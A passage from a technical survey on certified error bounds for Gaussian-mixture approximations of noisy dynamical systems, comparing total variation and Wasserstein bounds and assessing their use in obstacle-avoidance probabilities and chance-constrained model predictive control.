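Using the actual slope in each cell would barely tighten the total variation bound. The state stays close to zero, where the slope is nearly 0.8, so the error added at each step would fall only to about 0.078. The Wasserstein radius can be tightened more. For ρ = 2, replacing 0.025 with the root-mean-square distance from a point to the centre of its cell, about 0.0144, lowers the radius's limit to 0.058.

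The true errors are far smaller than the bounds. Replacing each cell by its centre slightly increases the variance of the state, and a rough calculation from this increase gives a long-run error of about 0.003 in total variation and 0.001 in 2-Wasserstein distance. The total variation error doesn't grow with time, although its bound does.

### When f expands

When L is above 1, the solution of the recursion still holds, but L^t grows with t. With L = 1.2, ε = 0.025 and no other uncertainty, the radius is 0.78 after 10 steps, 5.6 after 20 and about 1,365 after 50. When L = 1, the radius grows linearly, by ε + θ_ω per step.

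Sometimes this growth is real. The function f(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) has slope 1.5 at zero and drives the state towards either 1.29 or −1.29. Without noise, states that start at 0.01 and −0.01 are 2.5 apart after 15 steps. A small initial error can therefore become as large as the distance between the two final positions, so no valid bound can stay small for every starting distribution.

In other cases the growth comes from the choice of norm. Let f(x_1, x_2) = (0.5x_1 + 2x_2, 0.5x_2). Applying f repeatedly sends every state to zero, but its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is 2.12, because a small change in x_2 produces a large one in x_1. If we multiply the second coordinate by ten before measuring distances, the constant falls to 0.61 and the radius has a limit. This radius is also valid in the original coordinates, since the rescaling makes no distance shorter. However, quantization errors in the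 second coordinate now count ten times as much.

If f is bounded, the radius is bounded too. If no two values of f are more than D apart, the pair α = 0, β = D^ρ is valid for every location, and the radius is at most D + θ_ω at every step. For 1.5 tanh(x), D is 3. In experiments with bounded functions, Figueiredo and colleagues found that the bound stopped depending on the input radius once that radius was large enough, because the algorithm had switched most locations from α to β.

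Expansion also matters less over a short horizon. Prattis and colleagues measure the full state before each prediction, so the error starts from zero. Their mixture is exact for the first step because the present state is a single point. With the numbers above, L = 1.2 and ε = 0.025, the radius at the fifth step would be only 0.16.

### Does the total variation bound have to grow?

The theorem of 2024 carries the inherited error forward in full, although noise can blur two distributions into each other. How much a step is certain to reduce their total variation distance depends on Dobrushin's contraction coefficient η, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two distributions. As Polyanskiy and Wu (2014), in *Dissipation of information in channels with input constraints*, recall, Dobrushin showed that it is enough to compare single starting points:

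η = sup_{x, x′} TV(N(f(x), Σ), N(f(x′), Σ)).

To see why, suppose P and Q are a distance τ apart. They share a fraction 1 − τ of their probability, and the step affects the shared part identically. We can pair each point in the rest of P with points in the rest of Q. After the step, the distributions from each pair are at most η apart, so the total distance is at most ητ.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, the supremum depends on the diameter D of the range of f:

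η = erf(D / (2√2 σ)).

*Strong Data Processing Inequalities for Input Constrained Additive Noise Channels* (2015) defines the coefficient in the same way for additive noise and inputs between −A and A, where D is 2A. The total variation recursion then improves to

E_{t+1} = ηE_t + a_t,

and if a_t is at most a, the bound settles at no more than a/(1 − η).

For 0.8 tanh(x), D is 1.6. With σ = 0.5, the coefficient is 0.89, and the same cells add a new error of 0.016 per step. The bound settles at about 0.15, while the original recursion exceeds 1 after 63 steps. The coefficient is 0.89 rather than 1 because all the Gaussians that f can produce have 11% of their probability in common. With probability 0.11, one can therefore draw the next state from a fixed distribution without looking at the present state, which removes any error the present state carried. *Strong data processing inequalities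 and Φ-Sobolev inequalities for discrete channels* (2014) describes such a common part as a channel that erases its input with a certain probability.

With σ = 0.1, the two extreme Gaussians are 16 standard deviations apart and η differs from 1 by about 10⁻¹⁵. The limit still exists, but it is far above 1. Adding dimensions also pushes η toward 1. If four coordinates each range from −0.8 to 0.8, D doubles to 3.2, and η is 0.9986 even with σ = 0.5.

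For an unbounded f, such as 0.8x, η is exactly 1, even if the state is known to be usually small. Polyanskiy and Wu give an example of two distributions that both have probability 1 − t at zero, with the rest at a in one and at −a in the other. As a grows, noise of standard deviation 1 removes almost none of the difference between them, and a small enough t keeps the average size of the state small. They prove that if the mean square of a chain's state is bounded, its dependence on the starting point still tends to zero, but their bound on that dependence falls only like 1/log n after n steps.

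There is a better bound for contracting systems, which combines the two distances. If the noise is known exactly, θ_t also bounds the Wasserstein distance between the true and the approximate state after f acts and before the noise comes on top. Let Y and Ŷ be these two states, paired by the best transport plan. For a given pair, adding the noise produces two Gaussians with a total variation distance of erf(‖Y − Ŷ‖/(2√2 σ)). Averaging over the pairs, and using the fact that the error function flattens out as its argument grows, we get

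TV(P_t, P̂_t) ≤ erf(θ_t / (2√2 σ)).

In the example with σ = 0.1, this bound is 0.36 at step 13, where the original bound has passed 1, and it never exceeds 0.383. With the limit of 0.058 from the closer calculation, it never exceeds 0.23. The bound also works for 0.8x, because it requires contraction rather than a bounded range. But θ_t must be small compared with σ. At σ = 0.01 the same cells would give a bound of almost 1, so low noise still requires narrow cells.

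### Fifty steps compared with simulation

Figueiredo and colleagues (2025) tested their recursion over 50 steps. Their approximations are weighted points rather than Gaussian mixtures, but the radius accumulates in the same way. The table compares the 2-Wasserstein distance estimated from 500,000 samples with two formal bounds, one using a global Lipschitz constant and the other using the optimized pairs (α, β).

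| System | Step | Sampled distance | Lipschitz bound | Optimized bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network layer, three dimensions | 1 | 0.012 | 0.202 | 0.121 |
| | 10 | 0.010 | 0.345 | 0.160 |
| | 50 | 0.010 | 0.356 | 0.160 |
| Mountain car, two dimensions | 1 | 0.026 | 0.063 | 0.055 |
| | 5 | 0.041 | 2.94 | 1.44 |
| | 10 | 0.076 | 99.0 | 3.00 |
| | 50 | 0.068 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.18 |
| Quadruple tank, four dimensions | 1 | 0.082 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
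| | 10 | 0.077 | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| | 50 | 0.077 | 0.479 | 0.479 |

The network layer and the tank are both contractive, and their bounds settle as the theorem predicts. In the Lipschitz column for the network, each increase is about three quarters of the previous one. If L is about 0.75, the limit is 3ε, so a limit of 0.356 implies a quantization error of about 0.12 per step. The tank's bound peaks at 0.526 after eight steps and then falls, whereas a total variation bound could not fall. The tank's two bounds agree because the tank is linear, so the steepest slope is the same at every location.

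The mountain car is a standard test problem in which a weak engine has to drive a car out of a valley. The Lipschitz bound for this system reaches 1.1 × 10¹⁴ because it soon starts doubling at every step. The experiment seems to have used a Lipschitz constant of 2, although the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of the dynamics printed in the paper is only about 1.62. The smaller constant would still give a bound of several billion at step 50.

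The optimized bound levels off near 3 because the model clips both coordinates to the interval from −0.5 to 1.2. Figueiredo and colleagues present this leveling off as convergence to a fixed point despite L > 1. However, the bound gives almost no information about the quality of the approximation. Any two values of f are at most 2.41 apart, and replacing the noise by its mean would add an error of only 0.14. A bound of 2.55, which is lower than the reported 3.18, therefore holds however badly the points represent the state distribution.

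### Where the gap comes from

The sampled error of the network layer hardly changes between step 1 and step 50, but its optimized bound ends up 16 times as large. One cause is that the radius depends on slopes in parts of the state space that the system rarely visits. The layer applies an activation function to a weighted state plus weighted noise, with weights of 3, 1.5 and 1.2 on the three state coordinates. If the activation function is the sigmoid, which is consistent with an L of about 0.75, the first coordinate settles near 0.94, where its slope is 0.16, and the slopes of the other two are below 0.3. With these slopes the limit would be less than half of ε, compared with 3ε in the Lipschitz column. The proof can't use these slopes because the true distribution may have mass where the slopes are steeper.

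How much an error grows or shrinks in a step also depends on its direction. Figueiredo and colleagues give the example of a map that doubles the first coordinate and divides the second by ten. If the true state is a known point and the approximation places it ε away in the second coordinate only, the error after the step is 0.1ε. The bound for an uncertain distribution is 2ε, even as the uncertainty goes to zero, because it must also cover an error of ε in the first coordinate. The recursion uses this bound at every step after the first.

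Errors within a cell also largely cancel, as they do in total variation, but the radius adds up the distances regardless of direction.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because on average it makes the sampled distance too large. For ρ = 2, the squared Wasserstein distance to a fixed distribution is convex, so the squared distance from an average of several distributions is at most the average of their squared distances. The true distribution is the average of all the sample sets one might draw. The expected squared distance from a sample set to the approximation is therefore at least the true squared distance, if the program solves the transport problem exactly. In the extreme case of one sample from each of two copies of N(0, 1), the true distance is zero, but the root-mean-square distance between the samples is 1.41.

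With 500,000 samples in two to four dimensions, this effect should be small. It would be larger in ten dimensions, where the typical distance between neighbouring samples falls only as n^(−1/10), so 500,000 samples reduce it by a factor of less than four. A single estimate can also be too low by chance, so the sampled column indicates the size of the error but does not bound it.

Some of the looseness comes from bounding one step at a time. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest studying several applications of f together instead, and the mountain car shows how much this could tighten the bound. Without the clipping and a small cosine term, one step shifts the first coordinate by a constant and adds it to the second. This stretches distances by a factor of up to 1.62, so multiplying the bounds for 50 separate steps gives a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁰. Apart from constant shifts, though, the 50 steps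 together add 50 times the first coordinate to the second, which stretches distances by a factor of up to about 50.

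## What the bounds certify, and their use in control (2024 to 2026)

Safety requirements usually limit the probability of an event, such as entering an obstacle, and controllers are designed to keep an expected cost low. A distance between distributions is useful only if it gives guarantees about such probabilities or costs, and total variation and Wasserstein distance give different guarantees.

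### Event probabilities from total variation

If E_t is the total variation bound at step t, every event A satisfies

P̂_t(A) − E_t ≤ P_t(A) ≤ P̂_t(A) + E_t.

Suppose a requirement allows a probability of at most 10%. If the upper bound is below 10%, the system meets the requirement, and if the lower bound is above 10%, it doesn't. If 10% lies between the bounds, the answer is open until one refines the cells.

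In their 2024 paper, Figueiredo and colleagues tried this on the linear system with two starting Gaussians, with an obstacle in its path. They added E_t to the probability that the mixture gives to the obstacle and compared the result with 10,000 simulated runs:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated probability (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 38.0 | 20.9 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
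| Upper bound (%) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 21.5 | 42.1 | 25.6 | 8.5 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

At step 6, the probability of being in the obstacle is 38.0% in simulation and provably at most 42.1%. The paper gives no lower bounds, but E_6 is probably just under 4 percentage points, which would put the lower bound at about 35%.

At step 10, no simulated run was in the obstacle, but the upper bound on the probability of being there is 6.2%, nearly all of it from E_10 = 0.061. An additive bound can't certify a probability smaller than itself, so it can't be used to certify rare events. At the usual rate, the two-dimensional polynomial system that needed 121 components for a bound of 0.020 would need about 50 billion for a bound of one in a million.

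The same bound applies to expected costs if the cost has a limited range. For example, if the cost always lies between 0 and 10, its true mean is within 10E_t of its mean under the mixture. If the cost is unbounded, total variation does not bound the error in the mean, because even a tiny error in probability can matter a lot where the cost is very large.

### The probability of ever hitting the obstacle

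The table lists the probability for each step separately, but a route planner needs the probability that the system is in the obstacle at at least one of the ten steps. This is at most the sum of the ten single-step probabilities. The upper bounds add up to 115%, so they don't limit this probability. The simulated values add up to 80.8%.

Part of the problem is that summing the single-step probabilities counts some trajectories more than once. If 20% of trajectories enter the obstacle at step 5 and stay there at step 6, when another 10% arrive, the single-step probabilities are 20% and 30%. Their sum is 50%, although only 30% of trajectories ever hit the obstacle. The error bounds are also summed. They average 0.033 over the ten steps and so add 33 percentage points in total, even though each E_t already includes the errors of earlier steps.

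Removing probability from the mixture as soon as it enters the obstacle solves both problems. Let S be the set of safe states, and let M_t(A) be the probability that the state is in A at step t and has been in S at every step so far. M_t(S) is then the probability of no hit up to step t. To approximate it, start with the part of P̂_0 that lies in S and repeat three operations:

1. Divide S into cells R_k with locations c_k, cutting along the edges of the obstacle.
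2. Form the weighted sum of the Gaussians N(f(c_k), Σ), using the remaining mass M̂_t(R_k) of each cell as its weight.
3. Discard whatever this sum places in the obstacle, and call the rest M̂_{t+1}.

The weights now add up to less than 1, and the difference is the estimated probability of having hit the obstacle. If the obstacle has an irregular shape, a box around it gives a valid upper bound on that probability.

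The proof of the 2024 theorem carries over with small changes. Let D_t be the largest difference between M_t(A) and M̂_t(A) over all events A inside S. Then

D_{t+1} ≤ D_t + Σ_k M̂_t(R_k) · max_{x in R_k} s(x, c_k),

where s(x, c_k) is again the total variation distance between the next-state distributions from x and c_k. To see why the old error doesn't grow, take any event A in S. The chance of moving from x into A is a number between 0 and 1, and averaging such numbers over M_t instead of M̂_t changes the result by at most D_t. The new error has the same form as before. Discarding the mass in the obstacle adds nothing, because D_{t+1} only concerns events in S.

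The probability of having hit by step T is therefore within D_T of 1 − M̂_T(S). In the obstacle experiment, D_10 would be at most 0.061 with the published cells cut along the obstacle's edges, so the computed probability of hitting by step 10 would be off by at most 6.1 percentage points. The cuts can't increase the error because f is linear, and removing mass only lowers the weights. If every step adds an error of a, summing the hitting probabilities of the single steps gives a total error of aT(T + 1)/2, while removing the mass gives aT.

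An earlier paper, *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015), computes the probability of staying in a safe set forward in time, as a special case of approximating the density. It also reviews the backward computation, which starts at the last step and finds, for each state x, the probability V_t(x) of staying safe from step t onward. Averaging V_0 over the starting distribution gives the overall probability. The same V_0 can be reused for any starting distribution, but it must be accurate wherever the system might start, whereas the forward method needs cells only where the state is likely to go.

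Neither computation covers what happens between steps. The Dubins car in the 2024 experiments moves 1.5 units per step, so it could pass through a wall one unit thick without being inside it at any step.

### Means and costs from a Wasserstein radius

Let θ bound the Wasserstein distance between P and P̂, and let X and Y be a pair of states with these distributions under the best transport plan. Then E‖X − Y‖^ρ ≤ θ^ρ, and so E‖X − Y‖ ≤ θ as well. The difference of the means is the mean of the difference, so

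‖E X − E Y‖ ≤ E‖X − Y‖ ≤ θ.

If a cost g changes by at most G per unit of distance, the same argument gives

|E g(X) − E g(Y)| ≤ Gθ.

The distance to a target has G = 1, for example, so a radius of 0.355 determines the expected distance to within 0.355.

Adams and colleagues plot the bound on the state's mean as a circle of radius θ_t around the mean of each mixture. For a system that switches between five linear modes to steer around obstacles, they conclude from these circles that, in expectation, the state doesn't enter an obstacle before it reaches the target. This is a weak safety statement, because the mean can be outside an obstacle even when the state is probably inside it. For example, if the state is in an obstacle at 0 with probability 60% and at 5 with probability 40%, its mean is 2, which is well outside it.

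Squared costs have no fixed slope, but a radius with ρ = 2 still bounds them. For any reference point r, the triangle inequality for root-mean-square sizes gives

√E‖X − r‖² ≤ √E‖Y − r‖² + θ,

and the same holds with X and Y exchanged. If the mean squared distance from r is 1 under the mixture and θ is 0.1, the true value lies between 0.9² = 0.81 and 1.1² = 1.21.

### Event probabilities from a Wasserstein radius

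A small Wasserstein distance doesn't imply similar event probabilities, because a tiny shift can carry a lot of mass across the boundary of an event. The remedy is a safety margin. Let A^r be the set of all points within a distance r of A. If X is in A, then either Y is in A^r or the pair is more than r apart. By Markov's inequality, the latter has a probability of at most E‖X − Y‖^ρ / r^ρ, so

P(A) ≤ P̂(A^r) + (θ/r)^ρ.

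Figueiredo and colleagues cite bounds on probabilities as one reason for using this distance in 2025, but they don't derive one.

The margin can be large. For the network pendulum, the smallest radius after 20 steps was 0.355, with ρ = 2. If the last term may be at most 5%, the margin has to be

r = 0.355/√0.05 = 1.59.

Certifying that the pendulum avoids a region therefore requires adding up the mixture's probability in that region extended by 1.59 in every direction. Allowing only 1% instead of 5% raises the margin to 3.55, and allowing only 0.1% raises it to 11.2. The single path without noise, whose guaranteed error was 0.12 with known starting and noise distributions, would need a margin of only 0.54 at the 5% level.

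No formula that uses only θ can give a tighter bound in general. Suppose P̂ puts all its mass at 0 and A is the set of points at or above r. A distribution with 5% of its mass at r and the rest at 0 is at a 2-Wasserstein distance of r√0.05 from P̂, which is exactly the radius at which the formula gives 5%.

For a specific mixture, we can find the worst distribution in the ball directly by moving the mass closest to A into A first and stopping when the transport cost reaches θ^ρ. Take P̂ = N(0, 1), ρ = 2, the event x ≥ 3, and a radius of θ = 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation. The mixture's own probability is 0.13%. Moving everything above about 2.03 to the boundary at 3 raises the probability to 2.1%, 16 times the mixture's own. The formula with the best margin, r = 0.82, gives 3.0%.

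### Using the noise to convert one bound into the other

The worst distribution in this example has a point mass at 3. A state distribution can't have a point mass if Gaussian noise has just acted on the state, so Wasserstein distance can be converted directly to total variation.

The bound erf(θ/(2√2 σ)) for contracting systems already uses this effect. It holds for any f, since contraction only kept θ from growing. Here θ bounds the Wasserstein distance after f and before the noise, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in every direction. Since erf(z) is at most 2z/√π, it follows that

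TV(P, P̂) ≤ θ/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4 θ/σ.

This bound is slightly weaker than the error-function bound, but it makes it easier to see how small θ has to be. It is below 1 only if θ is less than 2.5σ, and a bound of 5% requires θ ≤ 0.125σ. If the noise varies by direction, σ is its smallest standard deviation.

The published radii after 20 steps are far too large for this:

| System | Smallest noise deviation | Best radius | Converted bound |
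|---|---|---|---|
| Network pendulum | 0.010 | 0.355 | 14 |
| Quadruple tank | 0.014 | 0.325 | 9.2 |
| Double spiral | 0.010 | 0.093 | 3.7 |

The conversion also requires knowing the exact noise distribution, which these experiments don't assume. For the double spiral, the noise could be any distribution within 0.01 of the estimated Gaussian, including one on only four points, which doesn't smooth anything.

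The conversion works best when the noise is substantial and accurately known, and when the grid has many points. Predictive control with a short horizon comes closer to these conditions because its error resets to zero at every measurement.

### Planning control inputs with the mixture

In August 2026, Prattis and colleagues published a model predictive controller that plans with these mixtures. At every step, the controller measures the state, optimizes the inputs for the next N steps and applies only the first. The inputs must satisfy chance constraints, which require the probability of violating h(x) ≤ 0 to be at most ε_k at each predicted step k.

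The controller replaces the unknown state distribution with a mixture whose components have weights w_l, means μ_l and the noise covariance Σ. Near each mean it treats h as linear, so h(x) is approximately Gaussian for that component. The chance constraint becomes

Σ_l w_l Φ(h(μ_l)/‖∇h(μ_l)‖_Σ) ≤ ε̄_k,

where ‖v‖_Σ is √(vᵀΣv), the standard deviation of the noise along v. The limit ε̄_k is smaller than ε_k, to leave room for the mixture's error. If the original limit is 1%, for example, the controller might plan for 0.5%. Each predicted step needs only one such inequality, however many components the mixture has.

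The formula gives the exact probability under the mixture when the constraint is affine (linear plus a constant), such as "stay to the right of this line". It is only a heuristic for curved constraints, and the paper proves no error bound for them.

The expected cost becomes the weighted sum of the costs at the component means. For a quadratic cost with matrix Q, this leaves out only the trace of QΣ, which doesn't affect which inputs are best as long as the optimizer can't change Q by adjusting a feedback gain. Prattis and colleagues also bound the remaining error of a quadratic cost by a multiple of the Wasserstein radius. Their multiplier includes the expected squared distance under the true distribution. This value is unknown, but the root-mean-square inequality above gives an upper bound.

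**How small the radius must be.** For affine constraints, they bound the square of the error in the constraint probability. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction and θ is the Wasserstein radius, the result is

(error)² ≤ √(2/π) · θ/σ.

The square makes this condition strict. One of the paper's test systems has σ = 0.032 and a limit of 1%. Planning for 0.5% leaves a margin of 0.005, and the inequality then requires θ to be at most one millionth. The conversion by noise also applies here, because the controller assumes a known noise distribution with Gaussian components. This conversion bounds the error itself by 0.4 θ/σ, so θ can be as large as 0.0004, which is 400 times what the inequality allows. It gives the tighter bound whenever either bound is below 1.

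The experiments use only three locations per step. On the three-dimensional test system with Gaussian noise, replacing the first predicted Gaussian with three points causes an error of about 0.047. With this error, the conversion allows the constraint probability to be wrong by up to 59 percentage points, and the published inequality gives a value above 1. Prattis and colleagues don't report radii for their experiments, but say their theorem may require more than three locations.

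If the closed-loop map is Lipschitz and the constraints are affine, the theorem guarantees that, with a large enough mixture, every plan meeting the tightened constraints also meets the original ones. For quadratic costs, it also guarantees that the plan is worse than the best possible one by at most a sum of terms proportional to the radii.

This second bound leaves out the performance lost by tightening the constraints. Suppose the next state is u + η, where η has distribution N(0, 1), and the controller chooses u to minimize the expected squared state while keeping the state at or above 0 with probability 99%. The best choice is u = 2.33, which gives an expected squared state of 6.41. Tightening the requirement to 99.5% raises u to 2.58 and the expected squared state to 7.64. The mixture is exact after one step, so the radius is zero and the published bound allows no difference between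 these two values. The proof assumes that the best plan also meets the tightened constraints, but u = 2.33 does not.

**What "open-loop" excludes.** The guarantee concerns one plan, made at one moment and carried out for all N steps. The real controller replans after every step, so the inputs it later applies are not the ones in that plan. Prattis and colleagues state that their theorem therefore doesn't establish three properties of the running system:

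- *Recursive feasibility.* An unlucky disturbance can put the system in a state from which no plan meets the constraints.
- *Constraint satisfaction in closed loop.* The rate of violations in operation may differ from the rate in each plan.
- *Stability.* The state may not settle near its target.

They suggest that suitable conditions at the end of the horizon and further tightening could recover these properties.

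The chance constraints also apply to each step separately. For a plan with 15 steps and a limit of 1% per step, they guarantee only an 85% probability of no violation. If a controller in operation steers as close to an obstacle as the limit allows, with an independent 1% risk at each of 100 steps, it has a 63% probability of violating the constraint at least once.

### Results against other controllers

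Prattis and colleagues compared four controllers on the same 20 sequences of random disturbances. The nominal controller ignores the noise, and the Gaussian controller propagates only the mean and covariance. The scenario controller plans for 20 sampled disturbance sequences at once. The mixture controller uses three locations per predicted step.

The double vortex is a two-dimensional system in which the controller must steer around two elliptical obstacles. These constraints are curved, so the theorem doesn't apply. The planar robot follows the Dubins car equations and tries to get as close as possible to a line without crossing it. The noise is either Gaussian or has two peaks. The nominal controller never completed a run without a violation.

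| System and noise | Controller | Average cost | Average largest violation | Time per step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double vortex, one peak | Gaussian | 46.6 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| | Scenario | 29.8 | 0.12 | 156 |
| | Mixture | 29.6 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Double vortex, two peaks | Gaussian | 48.1 | 0.29 | 6.9 |
| | Scenario | 42.6 | 0.17 | 136 |
| | Mixture | 44.9 | 0.0 | 249 |
| Planar robot, one peak | Gaussian | 79.9 | 0.00 | 15 |
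| | Scenario | 80.8 | 0.1 | 550 |
| | Mixture | 80.0 | 0.00 | 86 |
| Planar robot, two peaks | Gaussian | 92.0 | 0.00 | 27 |
| | Scenario | none valid | 0.16 | 665 |
| | Mixture | 86.8 | 0.07 | 483 |

The mixture controller's advantage is clearest in the double vortex with one-peaked noise, where the Gaussian controller overestimates the uncertainty and takes a long detour that raises its cost by more than half. With two-peaked noise in the double vortex, only the mixture controller has no violations.

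The results for the planar robot are less favourable. With one peak, the Gaussian controller does equally well in about a sixth of the time. With two peaks, the mixture controller has a 6% lower cost but violates the constraint, while the Gaussian controller doesn't. The average violation is 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.18, which would fit two or three runs exceeding the constraint by about half a unit. Prattis and colleagues attribute these violations to the guarantee being open-loop and to the small number of locations.

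The cost column averages only the runs without violations, so it can understate the cost of a controller that fails on the difficult runs. One entry also seems to contain a misprint. The scenario controller's violation for the one-peaked planar robot is listed as 0.1 with a standard deviation of only 0.01, which would mean that all 20 runs violated the constraint, but the table gives a cost for valid runs.

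Twenty runs are also too few to check a 1% limit. Even if the true chance of a violation were 14% per run, 20 runs would have no violations about 5% of the time.

Speed is another obstacle. The optimization itself is faster than in the scenario controller in all four cases, but propagating the mixture adds a large overhead. In the two-peaked double vortex, computing an input takes 249 milliseconds on a laptop, but the system needs a new one every 100 milliseconds. For the planar robot, the computation takes 483 milliseconds, and the time step is 300 milliseconds. Prattis and colleagues expect parallel computation to reduce the overhead substantially.

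They also hold the component weights and the shape of the grids fixed during the optimization to keep it smooth. They say this only increases the radius, but the usual formula for the radius requires weights that match the probabilities of the cells. One could therefore rerun the full propagation with the final inputs and many more points, and accept the plan only if that certificate is good enough. This would be slow but would suit plans made in advance.

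### Errors outside the bounds

The radius for the network pendulum applies only to the network. Extending it to a real pendulum requires a bound κ on the difference between the real pendulum's map F and the network f, so that ‖F(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ κ for every state x. Applying F and f to the same random state then gives a transport plan that moves no mass farther than κ, so each step adds κ to the radius, just as it adds the noise radius. By the formula fitted to the pendulum results, κ = 0.01 would add about 0.21 over 20 steps.

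Total variation is more sensitive to the same mismatch. If κ equals the standard deviation of the noise, each step can add as much as 0.383 to the distance, so the bound exceeds 1 after three steps.

Finding κ is difficult because prediction errors on test data cover only the states in that data. If the plant's equations are known, linear bound propagation can bound the difference between them and the network over a whole region. If the plant is known only from measurements, κ must rest on an assumption, such as a limit on how quickly F can change between measured states.

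If the true noise distribution differs from the assumed one by ν in total variation, each step can increase the total variation bound by as much as ν. Underestimating the standard deviation of one-dimensional noise by about a tenth gives a ν of about 0.046, which adds at most 0.46 to the bound over ten steps.

The Wasserstein method allows for such errors through the noise radius, which the user must supply. *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance* (2026) addresses this need by studying how to learn a distribution with a bound on the error.

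A noise radius doesn't cover dependence between steps. Suppose f(x) = x and the noise at each step has standard deviation 0.1. If the disturbances are independent, their sum after 20 steps has standard deviation 0.45. If the disturbance takes one random value and keeps it, as a steady wind might, the sum has standard deviation 2. The noise at each step has the same distribution in both cases, so you couldn't tell them apart from data on single steps.

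The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but programs round every number. The rounding error is usually tiny compared with bounds of 0.01 or more, but it can matter for small probabilities. For example, the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds 6 is about 10⁻⁹, but a single-precision program that computes it as 1 − Φ(6) returns exactly zero, because the closest number below 1 that it can represent is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸. Computing Φ(−6) instead avoids this particular error. A strict guarantee requires interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, in both the network bounds and the cell probabilities.
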